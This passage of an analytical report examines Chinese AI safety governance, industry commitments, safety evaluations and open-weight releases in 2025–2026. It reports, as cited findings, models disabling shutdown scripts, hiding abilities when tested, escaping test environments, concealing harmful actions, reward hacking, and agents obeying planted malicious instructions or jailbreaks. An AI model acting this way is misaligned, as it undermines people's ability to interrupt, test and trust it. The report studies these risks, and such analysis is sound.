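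The six priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were more conventional. They cover the grading of application risks, companies' security capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. Agents and guardrails are relevant to loss of control, but none of the six is specifically about weapons misuse. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended TC260's May meeting and discussed 16 proposed national standards. In July, China released a draft standard on grading the risks of AI applications, which China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 had asked organisations to help write the standard, so this part of the framework took about ten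 months to become a public draft.

The CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk. This is a narrower risk than an AI system escaping all human direction, but the safeguards for the two overlap.

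### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, now treats loss of control as a current concern as well as a future one. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It says such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. The preface also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to foresee and control that process.

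The same document makes the innovative development of AI the "first priority". It commits TC260 only to studying shared norms for catastrophic risks, a task that Framework 2.0 had already set. It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Since this is a trade issue, not every risk in the framework is evidence of concern about catastrophe.

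The new version is still voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That gives companies a practical reason to follow it, but regulators would need good tests to judge whether they do. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. His comment suggests that the government is better at describing risks than at checking models for them.

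### Does any binding duty concern catastrophic risk?

China's domestic rules have apparently not yet begun to address severe AI risks. No published AI rule clearly requires a Chinese developer to test for catastrophic misuse or loss of control, or to hold back a model that fails such a test.

The ethics-review measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026 come closest to addressing severe AI risks. Universities, research institutes and companies must create ethics committees and have AI projects reviewed before they begin. Certain high-risk projects need another review by outside experts. Unlike the generative AI regulation, these measures cover research before any product exists, so a committee could use them to stop a dangerous experiment. Their effect depends heavily on what reviewers have to look for, and state bodies were still planning the supporting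 standards that spring. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also covers a binding regulation on AI companions, issued eight days later. The regulation protects people from real harm by banning virtual partners for minors and requiring providers to intervene when users are in danger, but it doesn't address the harms that frontier AI safety focuses on.

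A general AI law could fill the gap. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Three groups of scholars have since written their own drafts:

- The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and technically prevent catastrophic crises, including those caused by loss of control.
- Scholars centred on the China University of Political Science and Law have called for rules on frontier safety standards, emergency response and accountability for extreme risks.
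- A group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. It would ban some uses outright and leave most details to later regulations.

Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy's group, has gone furthest, arguing that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. None of the voluntary frameworks gives the state this power over private laboratories. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive law. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. A senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was accelerating research into AI legislation, but the legislature had already promised such research in March 2025.

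### Economic cycles, safety and political control

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which the government tightens control when China's technology and economy are strong and loosens it when they are weak. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy rebounded from the pandemic, regulators punished technology companies and wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They eased off after ChatGPT appeared and growth fell to about 3 per cent. Since DeepSeek released R1, China's technological strength and economic weakness have pulled policy in opposite directions.

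The theory fits much of what followed. Regulators tightened labelling, but no AI law appeared. The final regulation on AI companions strengthened protection for children but dropped a requirement for human staff to take over conversations in emergencies, which companies would have struggled to meet. But almost any mixture of strict and lenient rules would fit a theory of opposing pressures. Singer and Sheehan generalise from only one crackdown and one relaxation, and they acknowledge that the split makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

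Their theory is less useful for severe risks, because it mostly describes control over companies and information. TC260 first wrote about AI seeking power in September 2024, when, by their account, China still felt behind and was loosening its rules. It expanded the passage in 2025 and again in 2026, as models became more autonomous and researchers reported more troubling behaviour. Technical developments explain that sequence better than the economy does. The cycle may still explain why so little of the guidance became law.

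Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, is more positive, arguing in a 2025 op-ed that China's regulations and standards show that it takes AI safety seriously. Tse knows this work well, but he has a stake in its reputation because Concordia AI joined TC260's new working group in 2026. Even so, Concordia AI is careful to say in its newsletter when a document creates no new duties. The standards work supports Tse's view, since a government with no interest in loss of control would be unlikely to have its main standards body return to the subject every year or to put the head of a leading AI laboratory in charge of it.

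The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese Communist Party's media and political language, replies that the Chinese state's idea of safety includes political control. This objection is largely right about binding law. The pre-release test covers loyalty to official values before anything else, and misinformation is the prime example of a top-level AI emergency. Counting regulations and standards therefore overstates China's work on catastrophic risk.

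The objection is weaker against TC260's passages on severe risks. Keeping weapons data out of training and building ways to interrupt an agent contribute little to censorship. Sheehan and Singer suggest the party might want such safeguards anyway, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's. A government can worry about both censorship and severe risks, and could use the regulatory tools it built for one to address the other. The CAC already assesses services before release, keeps a register of them and can expect companies to report incidents. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing assessment without waiting for a general AI law, although the exemption for open-source releases would still leave out many of China's most capable models.

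## Did Chinese developers change how they test and release models?

The legal exemption for open-source releases leaves most decisions about dangerous capabilities to the companies that build the models. Until mid-2026, those companies published little evidence that they tested for severe risks. Then two leading companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, delayed a model or limited its abilities because hackers might misuse it.

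### Two sets of promises

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Three of the signatories are Chinese: Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI. All three also endorsed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and ten other companies.

AI Frontiers describes the Chinese text as closely mirroring the Seoul one. The two are similar on testing but differ on what a company must do when a test goes badly. The table compares the Seoul text with Concordia AI's summary of the six Chinese pledges.

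| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Not among the six pledges |
| Failed safeguards | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the threshold | Not among the six pledges |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Improve transparency and allow outside oversight |
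| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Test rigorously, for example by having people attack the model to find its flaws |
| Research | Keep investing in ways to assess and reduce risks | Advance frontier safety research, especially on agents and robots |

Outsiders can catch a company that crosses a threshold it set in advance, but a company that has promised only rigorous testing can find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

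CAICT, the think tank behind the Chinese commitments, asked signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then published short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the summaries as too generic to give much insight into any one company.

The signatories' pledges changed slightly when CnAISDA hosted their renewal at WAIC in July 2025. The sixth pledge now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk scenarios, but did not define those risks. A seventh committed companies to international dialogue. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but Concordia AI counted five new signatories on top of the original 17, a count that would include DeepSeek. The organisers may have carried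 over the names from December.

AI Frontiers found in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. By November 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR, an American evaluation group, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none came from a Chinese company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which put Z.ai more than a year past the Seoul deadline.

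Compliance outside China was also poor. The French developer Mistral, another Seoul signatory, had no full framework either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a red line.

### Thresholds from a state-backed laboratory

China's most detailed risk thresholds came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. The framework builds on lab director Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should advance in proportion to capability.

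The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets two lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable danger. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The Chinese industry commitments contain no such rule.

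The laboratory then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical misuse.

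These tests were a substantial advance on earlier Chinese work. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that its methods and choice of risks had moved closer to Western ones. But the laboratory also builds models, and the framework set its own red lines, so it is only modestly reassuring that no model crossed them. Commercial developers were also free to ignore the framework.

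### Why more papers need not mean safer products

Concordia AI had counted growing numbers of Chinese safety papers up to May 2024, and it described a large number of technical papers in early 2025. It highlighted seven from that quarter but mentioned authors at Chinese companies for only two, from Alibaba and the social platform Xiaohongshu. The rest came mostly from universities and state-backed institutes, which do not decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model.

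In one of the seven, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University built a simple detector that spots harmful prompts sent to models that handle both images and text. It reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 80 per cent to below 5 per cent in the laboratory, but it will help users only if companies install it.

Other papers measure a danger without reducing it. In *Nuclear Deployed*, researchers from Tsinghua and elsewhere ran 14,400 simulations of high-stakes decisions with 12 leading models. Many models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them, and models with stronger reasoning often posed higher risks.

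Safety findings can also become outdated quickly. In late 2025, AI Safety in China described PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and academic partners. None of the seven models tested could get past real cyber defences, and the researchers concluded that models at the time were not yet a significant threat. Less than a year later, Z.ai considered its new model's hacking ability serious enough to delay the release.

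### What outside testers found

CAICT published the results of its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in November 2025. It rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and controllable for one. In the tests, people without expertise who asked for malicious programs in plain language obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In 9.5 per cent of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.

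CAICT is part of the industry ministry and has an interest in the success of Chinese AI companies, so these unflattering results are more credible. In 2026, it invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Concordia AI began regular testing in late 2025 with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform tracks four types of risk in models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. Concordia AI scores each model's capability and safety and uses both scores to produce a risk index. Its first report found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

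The trends for Chinese models were mixed. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models first became riskier for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, then less risky. Because leading models were generally becoming more capable, better safeguards probably explain much of the decline in risk. Tencent's Hunyuan models showed the opposite trend on biological risk. The platform also tested 31 ways of getting around a model's refusals, and only the GPT and Claude families, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

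In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had just launched a new version of the platform, so the new figures may not be comparable with those from 2025. Concordia AI is also a safety organisation, which gives it a reason to draw attention to rising risks.

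The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a harsher verdict on DeepSeek in September 2025, after comparing three of its models with leading American ones. Under a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI had an interest in this comparison because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. But Concordia AI also found that the safeguards of the leading American model families were harder to get around.

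Chinese companies still rarely published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. The total also includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such results, so 3.6 per cent probably understates the current share.

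The Future of Life Institute also gave Chinese developers poor grades in July 2026. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of CnAISDA, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. xAI and Mistral also failed, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, although the institute praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

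Z.ai and DeepSeek both had a D in the previous edition, and both grades had since fallen, DeepSeek's to an F. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of the decline. The institute also campaigns against extreme AI risks, and one indicator is whether companies endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. I would put more weight on the missing frameworks, which anyone can check, than on the exact grades.

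### DeepSeek's safety record

DeepSeek published its fullest account of R1's safety in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. The company tested R1 on public sets of harmful requests and on its own test questions. It also tested the model in many languages and against attempts to get around its safeguards. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that a separate filter made its online service safer. People who download the weights can run R1 without that filter.

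These tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but did not establish how much the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it could carry out a cyberattack or resist human control. The paper disclosed more than many Chinese releases did, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging catastrophic risk.

DeepSeek did not keep up even this level of disclosure. It released V3.2 with open weights in December 2025, apparently without testing its safety first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. It may have tested the model privately. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's work to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without properly doing its task. That work is relevant to loss of control, but it does not replace a safety report on each model.

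### Hacking ability and the releases of 2026

Z.ai made the clearest change to a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws.

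Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the two-week delay, then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay may help defenders find and fix some flaws, but criminals get the same model afterwards. Still, Z.ai accepted a delay in a highly competitive market, which is stronger evidence of change than another signed pledge.

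On 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable of hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters, reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. On Moonshot's internal test, the model scored 81 per cent, while a version without these limits scored 90.5 per cent.

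This approach should last longer than a filter, because someone who downloads the weights cannot simply switch it off. But the model outperformed its predecessor at cyberattacks, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not reverse it. The company also said it aimed not to release open weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability. If that limit means the best model already available, Moonshot could still release more dangerous models as its rivals do.

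In August, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level AI data and safety department under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work mainly as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its name alone is not evidence that it works on catastrophic risk.

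### Should China keep releasing its best models openly?

Chinese models are now capable enough to make this question urgent. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the weights became public, too late to influence the release. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was about six months behind the leading American models.

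The main objection to open release is that a company cannot take a model back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce safeguards once people have downloaded the weights. After GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open models with hacking skills close to those of the most advanced models. OpenAI would benefit from limits on open models because it sells access to closed ones, but the warning could still be right.

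Moonshot replies that open models let more organisations check their own software for flaws. They do, but defenders have to find and repair weaknesses across many systems, while an attacker may need only one. Concordia AI's 2025 tests are better evidence for openness. Open and closed models were broadly similar in safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed. A ban on open weights would therefore miss many poorly protected models. The case for restrictions is strongest for open models that give attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

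Beijing also has political and commercial reasons to keep models open. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve China's image. He concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged his audience at WAIC in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

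Officials may still restrict the most dangerous models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs of a system with different rules for different levels of risk. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restricting exports of tools that automatically find software flaws. Concordia AI's newsletter concluded that these controls would not end open-weight releases.
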